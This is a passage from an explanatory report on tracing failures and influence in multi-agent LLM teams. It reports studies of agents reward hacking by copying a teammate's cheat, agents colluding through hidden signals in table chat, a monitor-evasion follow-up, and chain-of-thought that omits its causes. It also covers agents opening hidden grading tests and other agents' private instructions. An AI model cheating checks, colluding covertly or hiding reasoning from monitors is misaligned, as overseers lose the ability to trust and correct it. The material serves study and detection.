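*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, the best-known list of failure types. Its 14 types fall into three groups, covering system design, misalignment between agents, and the checking of results. Human experts developed the types by reading transcripts, and an AI model then helped apply them to more transcripts. The current version covers 1,642 runs, and about 32 percent of the failures it records fall under misalignment between agents. In an earlier version, with just over 200 runs, the figure was 36.9 percent, which later work such as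 *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still cites.

"Misalignment between agents" covers more than bad communication. The most common of its six types, at 13.2 percent of all failures, is an agent acting differently from what its reasoning concluded, which can happen to an agent working alone. Failing to ask for clarification accounts for 6.8 percent, ignoring another agent's input for 1.9 percent, and withholding information for 0.85 percent. The last two may be undercounted, since a reader has to know what an agent knew to notice that it kept something back. The figures measure how often each type occurs, and an error in a failed run did not necessarily cause the failure.

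The runs come from systems in which agents share a coordinator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that several MAST failure types, such as losing the conversation history, depend on a shared process and do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Teams whose agents work for different people also fail in ways that MAST has no category for.

### Replacing a message and running the team again

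The labels and counts both depend on how someone interprets the log. An engineer can test that interpretation with a rerun like the one in the cable example, replacing a message instead of deleting it.

*DoVer* (2025) builds a debugging tool on this idea. The tool hypothesizes which message caused the failure, edits that message and reruns the team to see whether it does better. The system must have saved enough of its state to restart from the middle of a run. DoVer edits only the text messages of the orchestrator, the agent that assigns work to the others, so it cannot repair a failure caused by a missing tool.

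Chen and colleagues let their AI investigator rerun the team from the steps it suspected. Its accuracy at identifying the step that caused the failure rose from 30.3 to 33.3 percent, about seven more correct answers in 220 runs. The cable example suggests why the gain wasn't larger. A successful rerun shows that correcting one step was enough to save the run, but correcting a different step may also have been enough.

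A single rerun can also mislead, so the engineer should rerun the original message as often as the edited one. Otherwise the engineer may credit the edit for a success that the team would have had on a second attempt without it.

### The same cheat under different labels

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the largest set of such experiments on agents' influence over each other. Reward hacking means passing an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's design and predictions in advance. The agents got programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed that test, or report the error. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test.

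GPT-5.6 Luna agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled the code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it failed. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

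That comparison alone would not show which part of the file had influenced them. In further experiments, Vaid took a file containing a real agent's cheat and changed one thing at a time:

- With the cheat labelled "accepted", 96 percent of agents cheated. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the decision reduced this to 68 percent.
- In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats. After seeing the cheat with the reviewer's decision, 59 of the 172 agents still cheated.
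- A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat left 20 percent of agents cheating if the cheat had no label, but 82 percent if the file said that it had been accepted.

The code was the same in the "accepted" and "audit" versions, so the difference must come from the label. Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning, but Vaid rightly treats the experiments as better evidence, because written reasoning can leave out what influenced a model. The label is only part of the explanation, because many agents copied a cheat that they knew had been rejected. Vaid suggests that the file also gave them working code for a test that no honest solution could pass.

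A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the file was still empty and there was nothing to copy. The team instructions said that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When Vaid removed it from the instructions of agents in teams, 4 of 68 did. Much of the first-round cheating therefore came from the operator's wording, and an inspector looking only for the agent that started it would have missed this cause.

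Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. This is weaker evidence of influence than the label experiments, because Vaid controlled only whether the planted agent cheated. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

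The results also vary widely between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used only GPT-5.6 Luna, and all of them used programming problems with a single faulty test. In most experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat.

These experiments measure influence over a whole group of agents, but an inspector usually wants to know about one. Vaid's numbers allow a rough answer. With no accepted cheat in the file, 44 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, and with one, 96 percent did. So out of every 100 agents, the cheat must have turned at least 52 from honest to cheating, and at most 56, since only 56 would have been honest without it. Leaving sampling error aside, between 54 and 58 percent of the agents that saw the teammate's cheat and then cheated would not have cheated without it.

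For GPT-4.1 the shares were 9 and 86 percent, and by the same calculation the teammate's cheat made the difference in at least about 90 percent of cases. A GPT-4.1 agent and a GPT-5.6 Luna agent that both read the file and cheated could leave identical logs. An inspector who blamed the teammate's example would be fairly safe with the GPT-4.1 agent but doing little better than guessing with the GPT-5.6 Luna agent, and could learn this only from the experiments.

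### What official texts require

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework for organisations that use several agents together. It is guidance, and does not commit the government to anything or require organisations to keep logs.

The framework distinguishes between agents controlled by one organisation, agents that several organisations deploy under agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no common authority. The difference affects attribution because only an organisation that controls all the agents can count on recording every message and rerunning the whole team. If B belongs to a supplier, the firm that owns A may have A's transcript and nothing of B's except the messages it sent. The risks Reid and colleagues list also include agents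 that hide signals from monitors and communication that drifts until people cannot follow it. Neither risk is specific to agents that exchange internal states, since both can occur in ordinary text.

The European Union's AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risky situations and monitor how the system is working. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

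The Act as passed in 2024 applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 12 refers to "events" and does not mention messages between agents. A provider whose agents exchange internal states would still have to record enough to identify risky situations. A log showing only that agent A sent agent B 40 megabytes at 14:02 would hardly be enough, but the Act does not specify what else the provider should keep.

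## When agents' text can be read but not understood

A complete log of messages is useful only if an inspector can work out what they mean. Wijk and colleagues could usually do this with the OpenAI agents' board. But in September 2026 Emergence, a New York company that develops AI agents, reported that its researchers could not understand around half of the messages that some groups of agents wrote, although the phrases consisted mostly of ordinary English words.

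### Ten agents in a simulated town

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's platform, which leaves agents to live together in a simulated world. The company built it because most tests give agents a single task and a score after minutes or hours, whereas agents at work may run for weeks or months and change their behaviour along the way.

In its second experiment, Emergence put ten agents in each of eight worlds with the same rules. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that seven of the worlds each ran on a single model and the eighth on a mixture. The agents had more than 34 places to visit, over 120 tools, New York's weather and real news. The experiment lasted 16 days, but the world that ran on Grok 4.3 collapsed on the fourth day.

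Nobody told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for it. In one world, an agent began to write "ledger remembers who" as a warning that no action would go unpunished. The others took it up, and the phrase appeared nearly 5,000 times, or about 30 times per agent per day. The researchers worked out what several other phrases meant:

| Phrase | World | Meaning | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
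| "clean null" | GPT-5.5 | A confirmed absence of any signal, which counts as evidence in itself | 863 |
| "name-first" | Claude Opus 4.8 | Taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it | 1,065 |
| "cold read" | Mixed models | An independent check that settles a dispute | 1,472 |

They could make nothing of others, such as "mouthless action-change" and "demurrage plus oral memory equals a valve that can't be ghosted".

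The researchers also measured the share of messages they could not understand. It rose sharply within days in three of the worlds, approaching 55 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 50 percent for GPT-5.5, and passing 40 percent for Claude Opus 4.8. It reached 20 percent for DeepSeek v4 Pro and stayed below 5 percent almost throughout for Qwen 3.7 Max and Mistral Medium 3.5.

Emergence ran each world only once, so these figures don't reliably rank the models. The ten agents in a world don't count as ten separate observations because they read each other's messages all day, and one catchy phrase on the second day could change how the whole town writes. Luck may well explain the gap between 55 and 40 percent but probably not the gap between 55 and 5 percent, though only more runs could confirm that. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, notes that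 agents used less slang where different models took part. But there was only one such world, and its agents used "cold read" more often than the GPT agents used "clean null".

### Why "secret language" overstates it

Euronews' headline *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026) is typical, and the headline on Fernández de Lis's article also attributes a motive to the agents. Baronchelli (2026) rejects both ideas in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*. Baronchelli, who has studied for twenty years how groups come to share words, finds no demonstration that the agents invented an entirely new language or hid their conversations on purpose. Some of their messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that did not clearly refer to anything.

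The jargon makes the 55 percent figure hard to use, because the count includes both dense messages and empty ones. An outsider who can't follow a message can't easily tell which kind it is, and if a phrase refers to nothing, an inspector has no meaning to recover.

Some of the stranger sentences also become clear once the agents' terms are explained. Downes quotes an Anthropic agent's remark about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time", which is hard to understand on its own. Baronchelli reports that agents in one world called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the sentence probably means that three reviewers criticised a paper and it improved after each review. Northeastern Global News' *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (2026) describes this kind of language as familiar words used in unfamiliar ways.

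Groups can also arrive at such words without anyone planning to exclude outsiders. In a 2006 model by Baronchelli and colleagues, each agent keeps a list of possible names for an object. When two agents meet, one says a name from its list. If the listener already has that name, both agents discard all their other names, and if not, the listener adds it. After enough meetings the whole population uses one name, although no agent can see the whole population or has authority over it. Baronchelli and Damon Centola found in 2015 that groups of people can do the same when they earn a reward for matching. Baronchelli and colleagues published the equivalent result for language models in 2025, as City St George's reports in *Groups AI agents spontaneously form own social norms without human help*.

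In that experiment, groups of agents also developed biases that their members did not have individually. An inspector who tested one agent alone could therefore be wrong about what a group would do, and quite possibly about the words it would settle on.

### Shorthand under time pressure

Unlike the Emergence agents, agents in *GlossoGen* have a particular reason to be brief. GlossoGen is a platform for studying how agents' communication changes. According to Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), Elias Stengel-Eskin and Simon Kirby led the project, which is part of a programme on how agents coordinate in complex, high-pressure settings.

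The agents work through a series of rounds, with a time budget of either 2,000 or 150 seconds. Some teams also have a "postmortem", a review stage between rounds. *GlossoGen* (2026) measures how far their messages depart from English with perplexity, which is based on how well an older language model, GPT-2, predicts each token:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability GPT-2 assigned to the token that came next. A perplexity of 20 means GPT-2's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a random pick from 20 equally likely tokens. GPT-2 was trained on English text, so unusual English has a higher perplexity.

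Agents with plenty of time had no need to depart from English. When they had 150 seconds, most runs failed, even with a postmortem. In the runs that succeeded, the agents went beyond abbreviating and wrote in a systematic code, which, according to the paper, most people would struggle to decipher without a lot of time and context. This code is better evidence of something like a new language than the Emergence phrases are. The effect of the time limit also suggests that engineers have some control over the problem, since an operator who penalizes every second or every word encourages agents to write this way.

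Perplexity can't replace a human reader. A list of part numbers would have high perplexity even if it were clear to an electrician. "Cold read done" would score much lower, but a newcomer wouldn't understand what it meant.

Suppose agents A and B in the cable example have worked together for a month, and once wasted a day because the lengths on a sheet turned out to be in feet. A now writes only "Tuesday's sheet again, so 91". The log has the sender, the recipient, the time and every word, but the inspector still can't tell from the words that the message is about units. The explanation is in the transcripts from the day they made the mistake, if the firm kept them.

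### A code in the table talk

With shorthand, an inspector at least notices that something needs explaining. Suppose instead that A and B have agreed that opening a message with "happy to help" means "the lengths are in feet". A's message about delivery dates would then look complete, and nobody would think to ask what else it meant. Hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one is called steganography.

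*Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites several results on how agents might come to write text that can be read but not understood. One paper from 2024 found that simple codes can emerge when training rewards the wrong thing, even without any instruction to hide information. Another, from 2026, showed that models with a coding environment and some means of coordinating can use secure forms of steganography. Having software reword every message before delivery is not always an effective defence, because some codes, such as one that depends on the subject of a remark, would survive any faithful rewording.

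Rose and colleagues looked for collusion in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In their hardest test, a game of blackjack, one agent counts cards and hides a signal in its table chat whenever the remaining cards favor the player, and its teammate then bets more. The two agents invent a new code before each game, according to the University of Oxford's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?*

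The detector starts with a probe, a simple classifier that turns an agent's activations into a score for how much they resemble those of a colluding agent. In its simplest form it gives each number in the activation vector *h* a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h + b

The researchers trained the weights *w* and the constant *b* on examples of agents that collude and agents that don't. The examples came from 50 committee scenarios in 17 fields, none of which involved cards.

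One agent's score is not enough, because collusion takes at least two and the inspector does not know which two. Among *n* agents there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 possible groups of two or more, which makes 11 groups for four agents and 1,013 for ten. For each group *G*, the inspector can ask how much more likely the observed scores *X* would be if that group were colluding than if nobody were:

Λ_G = p_G(X) / p₀(X)

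The inspector can then take the largest of these ratios or their average. As a simpler rule of thumb, the inspector can look for one very high score or for a split in the group's scores. Suppose four agents score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and four others all score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but only the first has two agents that score far above the other two. Rose and colleagues know of no rule that is best for every group size and signal strength, and none performed best on all their tests.

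The accuracy measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen colluding game gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On blackjack, the best method for each of four open-weight models (versions of Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen and DeepSeek) reached 0.99 to 1.00.

AI monitors that read the table talk did far worse. When asked to look for suspicious behaviour, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged every game, including the honest ones. A Claude Sonnet monitor that was shown examples of the probes' training data caught 11 of 20 colluding games. Strong monitors could tell colluding games from honest ones only after seeing a few examples of this type of code, and an inspector would not normally have such examples.

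The near-perfect figures are for the best method for each model, which the researchers could identify only by comparing results. An inspector facing a new team would have to choose a method in advance. The inspector would also have to decide how high a score should trigger an alarm, which ranking games correctly does not settle. Rose and colleagues mention a follow-up study by Das and colleagues (2026), in which agents knew that someone was monitoring them. The probes still ranked the games well, but the share of collusion they caught with a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

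The probes were less reliable in the other scenarios, such as sabotaged code reviews, and they carried over only partly to collusion that nobody had instructed. One likely reason is that every colluding agent in the training examples had been told to collude. The probes may have learned to recognise agents with secret instructions, which agents that drift into cooperating don't have. Text monitors don't help with uninstructed collusion either. In one environment where it arose, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes.

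The method also needs access to activations, which developers have for their own models and anyone has for an open-weight model. A firm that rents a closed model has only the text. Even when the method raises an alarm, it does not decode the message. A test can establish that some group is colluding without identifying its members, and an inspector might learn that agents colluded in a game without knowing which remark carried the signal. A later section covers the further problems of monitoring channels that carry no text.

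### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

An agent's chain of thought can be in clear English and still omit what determined its answer. In a 2026 test by Zhou and colleagues, most models rarely named a suggestion that had changed their answer. The researchers asked for those reports separately, so the result is only indirect evidence about the reasoning itself. Cemri and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence, since they recorded many cases of an agent acting against its own reasoning.

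How much this matters depends on what the inspector is looking for. Planning an attack over several days takes many steps of reasoning, which by Korbak and colleagues' argument must appear in the text. The Hugging Face case is consistent with this, as the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But nudging an agent from 300 to 91 may take no extra steps, so the nudge can work without appearing in the text. Chains of thought are therefore likely to be better for exposing a long plan than for identifying which message changed a decision, and attribution usually requires the latter.

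Training can also make the text less informative. Rose and colleagues say that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile under optimisation pressure, citing Baker and colleagues (2025) and Korbak and colleagues (2025). If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty equally well by giving up the bad plan or by no longer writing it down.

Public evidence on the newest models is hard to compare because the leading developers define legibility differently. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a response to Anthropic's account of studying new models during training, describes Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as "seemingly inventing their own internal language". Even if that description is fair, odd wording and unfaithful reasoning are separate problems. A model may reason in private shorthand that closely follows its computation,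 or it may make up a fluent explanation for an answer it has already reached.

### Checking words against actions

The argument for keeping agents' communication in text depends only on people being able to search the text, quote it and compare it with what the agents did. They can do this even if the text is incomplete or insincere, or if they only partly understand it.

Shorthand is the easiest case. An inspector puzzled by "cold read" can search for all 1,472 uses and start with the earliest, when the other agents did not know the phrase either. The inspector can also look at what happened after a word was used. Baronchelli notes that words such as HOLD and VETO acquired practical force on the OpenAI agents' board, so an inspector can learn their meaning from whether other agents stopped. If an agent in the cable job claims to have done a "cold read" of A's figure, the inspector can check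 the file log to see whether it ever opened the supplier's sheet. Two inspectors who disagree can quote the same sentence and argue about it in front of a third person. They would have much less to argue about if the evidence were a probe's score of 0.97, and the owner of an accused agent would have little to respond to.

Even the blackjack code leaves signs that an inspector can find without deciphering any remarks. With a record of the cards, the inspector can calculate when the deck favoured the player and check whether the teammate's bets rose at those moments. If they did so over many games, either the teammate was counting cards too or someone was telling it when the deck was favourable. Replaying the games without the table talk would help separate the two explanations. This method works because blackjack has a known right time to bet more. A committee vote has no such standard, so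 an inspector would find it much harder to identify suspicious votes.

Text is also much better at proving influence than at ruling it out. If B writes "A says the sheet is in feet, so I'll change this to 91", the inspector has a specific claim to test with a rerun. If B doesn't mention A, the inspector has learned very little. Suppose that the inspector starts with even odds that A's message changed B's answer, and that B behaves like the best of the nine models that did badly in Zhou and colleagues' test, naming a real influence 31 percent of the time, and never names a false one. After B's silence, the probability that A influenced it is

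(0.5 × 0.69) / (0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.41

So when the model doesn't mention the influence, the probability falls only from 50 to 41 percent. For a model that names its influences 1 percent of the time, it would stay close to 50 percent.

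## Teams that work through shared files instead of messages

The OpenAI agents improvised their board, but many developers now deliberately give agents a shared text store, such as a common notes file. An inspector can usually read this text as easily as a message, but it is harder to tell which agents have read it.

### A directory for agents without roles

Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, tested whether such a team achieves more than the same number of agents working alone. They started several copies of one model on the same virtual computer, with the same task and instructions. No agent had a special role or was in charge. Each had its own context and a folder for rough work, and the team shared a directory containing:

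- numbered slots, where each agent declared its approach
- a file of findings, with the evidence for them
- a file of negative results
- a log of scores
- an empty file for any rules the agents wanted to agree on.

An agent claimed a numbered slot by creating a folder with that number. Only one agent could create a folder with a given name, so two agents could not claim the same slot. Later agents had to choose an approach different from those already declared. An agent was supposed to adopt a teammate's approach only if it was clearly better on a measured result, if its own approach was blocked, or if time was running out. Even then, it had to keep one real difference so that the whole team would not pursue the same idea.

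Park and colleagues compared the result of a team of *k* agents with the best result from *k* agents that never saw each other's work:

| Task | Best agent working alone | Team | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, three agents | 1.4% of games solved | 4.6% | – |
| ARC-AGI-3, five agents | 2.2% of games solved | 8.0% | – |
| Packing shapes, three hours | score of 0.883 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
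| Compressing a classifier, four days | 3,160 bytes | 1,957 bytes | 2,461 bytes |

### Five agents against 33

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small grid games without instructions, so an agent has to work out the rules by playing. Park and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, because newer ones such as GPT-6 Astra now succeed easily at the games. They calculate that matching a team of three would take 13 agents working alone, and matching a team of five would take 33.

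To get these figures, they had lone agents try each game 64 times. If *s* of *n* attempts succeed, the chance that a random group of *k* attempts includes at least one success is

best@k = 1 − C(n−s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The figure of 33 depends on very few successes. Teams of five solved only four of the 25 games, and lone agents solved one of those four in 6 attempts out of 64, two of them once each, and the last never. A game solved once counts as 33/64, or 52 percent, for a group of 33. If lone agents had solved those two games twice each, the same formula would need only about 21 agents to match the team.

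The evidence is stronger for the game LP85, which teams of five solved in 65 percent of their trials. Lone agents failed all 64 of theirs, which suggests that a lone agent's chance of success is below about 5 percent. Even at 5 percent, five agents working separately would produce a success less than a quarter of the time. A single agent given five times the usual number of moves also did much worse than the team.

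In the packing task, an idea spread through the log. The agents had to write a program that fits Tetris-like pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. One agent noticed that its program left gaps, and proposed putting each piece where it would touch the most filled squares. Its own version was slow and barely improved the score for half an hour. A second agent rebuilt the method from the log entry, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to try every orientation of a piece. A third extended the rule to count the walls of the box. An inspector who compared only the programs could miss the connection between the first two agents.

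In the compression task, the agents had to make the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. Here they often recorded what they had borrowed. One wrote that it had "adopted" a teammate's smaller scoring layer after seeing the layer's measured size and accuracy, and combined it with its own design, which had fallen behind. Another agent then reduced the combined version to 1,957 bytes.

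### When separate agents did better

Park and colleagues explain the gains with a simple model. Let Xᵢⱼ be the time agent *i* needs for step *j* of a job. The fastest agent working alone takes

T_alone = minᵢ Σⱼ Xᵢⱼ

while a team that shares each finished step takes

T_team = Σⱼ minᵢ Xᵢⱼ

Suppose agent A needs one hour for the first step and five for the second, while agent B needs four and two. Either agent alone would take six hours. If A does the first step and B continues from A's result, they finish in three.

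The model assumes that agents can recognise a useful step and pass it on without extra effort. The games signalled when an agent had completed a level, and the other two tasks returned a score. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs for agents, often gives no reliable sign of progress before the end. There, teams of two succeeded 60.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.4 percent for the better of two separate attempts. The difference is about one and a half jobs and comes from only a handful of trials. The comparison also favours separate agents, because the grader counts the better of their two finished attempts, while a team leaves only one.

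Teams also need enough time to make up for the effort of coordinating. On the compression task, the team was behind for about the first hour. When five agents had to share the number of moves one agent normally gets on LP85, they made no progress after the first level and did worse than a single agent with the same number of moves.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar limit. A team of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 security flaws in 15 software projects, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of its discoveries were in code the separate agents weren't told to search. Within the same code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Finding one flaw often does little to help another agent find the next, so the agents may have had few steps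 to pass on.

### Messages, files and tokens

Unlike Park and colleagues, Destefanis and Aste (2026) compared a shared directory with direct messages. Their study, *When Agents Coordinate*, covered 1,902 runs by teams of coding agents. In one task, each agent held part of a specification and the team had to combine the parts. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps of a chain, so it mainly had to agree with its neighbours on what to pass along.

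On the specification task, teams of two, four and eight agents averaged 6.1, 28.5 and 71.3 messages per run. Much of the increase came from agents contacting each other for the first time. In teams of two, each agent sent the other about three messages, while in teams of eight, each agent sent each teammate an average of 1.27. On a longer chain, the total stayed at 47 messages when the team doubled from eight agents to sixteen, because the agents began addressing the whole team at once.

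Destefanis and Aste then required some teams to coordinate through files. On the specification task, this cut the tokens the agents wrote by about 25 percent with four agents and 42 percent with eight. An agent could write its part once for everyone to read instead of explaining it to each teammate. On the chain, the requirement raised the tokens they wrote by 17 and 10 percent, because those agents were already passing their work in files. On the longer chain with sixteen agents, it nearly doubled token use without improving the success rate.

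The 42 percent reduction is an average, and it ranged from 36 to 49 percent between two rounds of data collection. In one case, identical instructions produced 31.4 messages per run in one round and 2.0 in the other, so a firm that tries each arrangement only once could easily choose the wrong one.

More communication does not reliably improve the work. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), stronger models wrote more to each other but did not score higher. Most of their messages were progress reports to a lead agent that would receive the results anyway. Shared notes can also be wasteful. *AI Agents with Human-Like Collaborative Tools* (2025) found that an initially empty social board raised Claude Sonnet 4's costs by 23.2 percent, whereas a journal with earlier entries cut Claude Sonnet 3.7's output by 9.6 percent.

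### What a log of writes leaves open

Software teams already use version-control systems that record the author and time of each change. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also supports Agent Trace, an open standard for recording which contributions came from AI. These records show where a line came from, but an inspector tracing its influence also needs to know who read it.

Suppose agents A, B and C in the cable job share a notes file and edit it four times:

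1. At 09:00, A writes "distance: 300 metres".
2. At 09:10, B adds "supplier's lengths are in feet".
3. At 09:20, C changes the distance to 91 metres.
4. At 09:30, A adds "order 91 metres" at the end.

From the write log, it looks as if B noticed the mistake, C corrected the figure and A ordered the corrected length. Suppose the system also logged reads, and the log shows that B opened version 1 at 09:05, C opened version 1 at 09:06, and A opened version 2 at 09:12. Nobody opened the file again. C and A made their later edits with commands that change or add a line without displaying the rest of the file.

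| Possible influence through the file | Write log only | With the read log |
|---|---|---|
| A's 300 metres on B's note | Possible | Possible |
| A's 300 metres on C's correction | Possible | Possible |
| B's note on C's correction | Possible | Ruled out, since C read the file before B wrote |
| B's note on A's order | Possible | Possible |
| C's correction on A's order | Possible | Ruled out, since A read the file before C wrote |

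C must have found the mistake without B's note, perhaps by checking the supplier's sheet. A wrote the same figure ten minutes after C but had never seen C's correction, so B's note was the only correction in the file that could have influenced the order. A may also have gone back to the sheet, so only a rerun would show whether the note made a difference.

The read log is most useful when agents open different versions. If A had opened version 3, it would have seen B's note and C's figure together, and the log could not show which one influenced A. If the log recorded only that A opened the notes that morning, it would not rule anything out.

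Logs of file reads can also show behaviour that leaves no trace in the files. Destefanis and Aste found 234 runs in which agents had opened the hidden tests used to grade them, and 129 in which agents had opened another agent's private instructions. Nobody had told the agents to look for these files. The researchers then ran 244 more trials with harmless decoys in place of the real files. In 80 percent of these trials, an agent opened the decoy for the hidden tests.

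These counts are probably too low, because the log recorded reads made with the agents' standard file tools but missed those made with typed commands. Park and colleagues instruct their agents to use such commands on the shared directory, so this kind of log would miss much of what those agents read. A full transcript would include the commands and any text they returned. The "adopted" entries are useful leads, but an agent chooses whether to write them and may leave out what influenced it.

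### How much context agents should share

Developers also disagree about how much of each other's work agents should see. Cognition's June 2025 post *Don't Build Multi-Agents* gives two principles. One, as *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes it, is to "share full agent traces, not just individual messages". The other is that actions carry implicit decisions, which can conflict. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) gives the example of building a clone of the game Flappy Bird. If one agent draws the background and another draws the bird, each has to choose a style and may not think to tell the other.

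Anthropic described a different design in the same month. A lead agent divided a research question among subagents, which searched separately and reported back. According to company figures quoted in *evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, this design outperformed a single agent by 90.2 percent on an internal test and used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat.

LangChain's *how and when to build multi agent systems* argued that the two posts had more in common than their titles suggested, because reading is easier to divide between agents than writing. Two subagents that read the same article waste some tokens, but if they make incompatible changes to the same program, someone has to repair it. *AgentRoom* (2026) reports that two coding agents working in parallel silently overwrote each other's files, and that their merged work scored lower than a single agent's.

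Destefanis and Aste found a clear case of conflicting decisions when they divided an eight-step invoice calculation among teams of different sizes. With two or four agents, nine out of ten runs succeeded. With eight agents, all ten failed over whether to round at every step or only at the end. One agent's instructions said to pass on an unrounded tax figure, and the next agent's said to round everything at the end. In the smaller teams, a single agent had both instructions. This supports Cognition's worry, but it does not show that sharing full traces would have helped, since the teams of eight discussed rounding in every run without settling it.

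Both companies have since moved closer together. In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026) introduced a coordinator that assigns work to separate agents on their own virtual computers and can read everything they did. The following month, Cognition said that a narrower kind of multi-agent system now worked, where several agents contribute ideas "while writes stay single-threaded" (happen one at a time). One use is code review. ZenML's *multi agent systems in production code generation and review at scale* reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs per proposed change.

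Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* now advises developers to start with one agent, and warns that teams lose context at each handoff and typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same work. Anthropic's product documentation recommends a single session or subagents over a team when several agents would edit the same file. When Anthropic had teams build a game in August 2026, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided most conflicts by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

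The choice affects inspection, though neither company's argument is mainly about that. If every agent reads every other agent's full trace, an inspector knows what each agent had available but can rule out very few influences. A subagent that receives only a short brief has far fewer possible influences, and an engineer can change the brief and run the subagent again. Cognition's coordinator falls between these designs because it may read all the traces and pass something from one worker to another. An inspector would need the coordinator's transcript to find out whether it did.

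### Shared state with declared dependencies

*Beyond Text-Passing* proposes that agents share a structured "world model" instead of free-form notes. Every entry would have a type and have to obey fixed rules, and a graph would show which entries depend on which. A third component would divide up limited computing resources. The paper argues that passing text between agents makes a system less consistent, less efficient and harder to audit.

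In the cable job, the shared state might require every length to have a unit and a source. C's entry would contain the number 91, the unit metres, and a link to the supplier's sheet and the conversion from feet. If someone found an error in the sheet, the inspector could follow the links to every figure that depended on it. With ordinary messages, the inspector would have to find those connections by reading the messages.

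*Beyond Text-Passing* presents this design as a blueprint, and its abstract reports no experiments. Other studies support parts of the idea. CooperBench's *team harness ablation report* found that, on a set of 50 tasks, a pair of coding agents solved 11 fewer without their shared task list and 16 fewer without their shared notes. Removing either one made the pair perform worse than a single agent. *CoAct* found that a minimal structure for coordination gave better results than unstructured communication and used tokens more efficiently than free discussion. Both studies measured how well the agents worked, but neither tested whether an inspector could trace an error more easily.

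Zhu and Pu's tests with planted faults come closer to supporting the claim about auditing, but they compared fuller logs with thinner ones, and a team that sends messages can also keep a full log. To test the claim directly, someone would have to plant the same errors in teams that share files and teams that send messages, then compare how often inspectors found the source.

An inspector would also need to check the links. If C had read B's note but listed only the supplier's sheet as its source, the graph would look complete even though it left B out. A read log would show that C had opened the note.

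## Several workers writing into one live context: Group Think and Hogwild! Inference

In the notes-file example, a read log could rule out some influences, but it would be useless in a shared live context. Agents there see each other's words as they appear, without opening anything, so the log would contain the same entry for every token.

Group Think (Hsu and colleagues, 2025) and *Hogwild! Inference* (Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues, 2025) both run several copies of one model at the same time, all writing into one live context. They use models that had not been trained to work this way.

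### One slot for each agent

In Group Think, every agent writes one token per step. If *I* is the prompt and Xₖ⁽ⁿ⁾ stands for the first *k* tokens of agent *n*, the agent's next token is

xₖ₊₁⁽ⁿ⁾ = Think(I, Xₖ⁽¹⁾, Xₖ⁽²⁾, …, Xₖ⁽ᴺ⁾)

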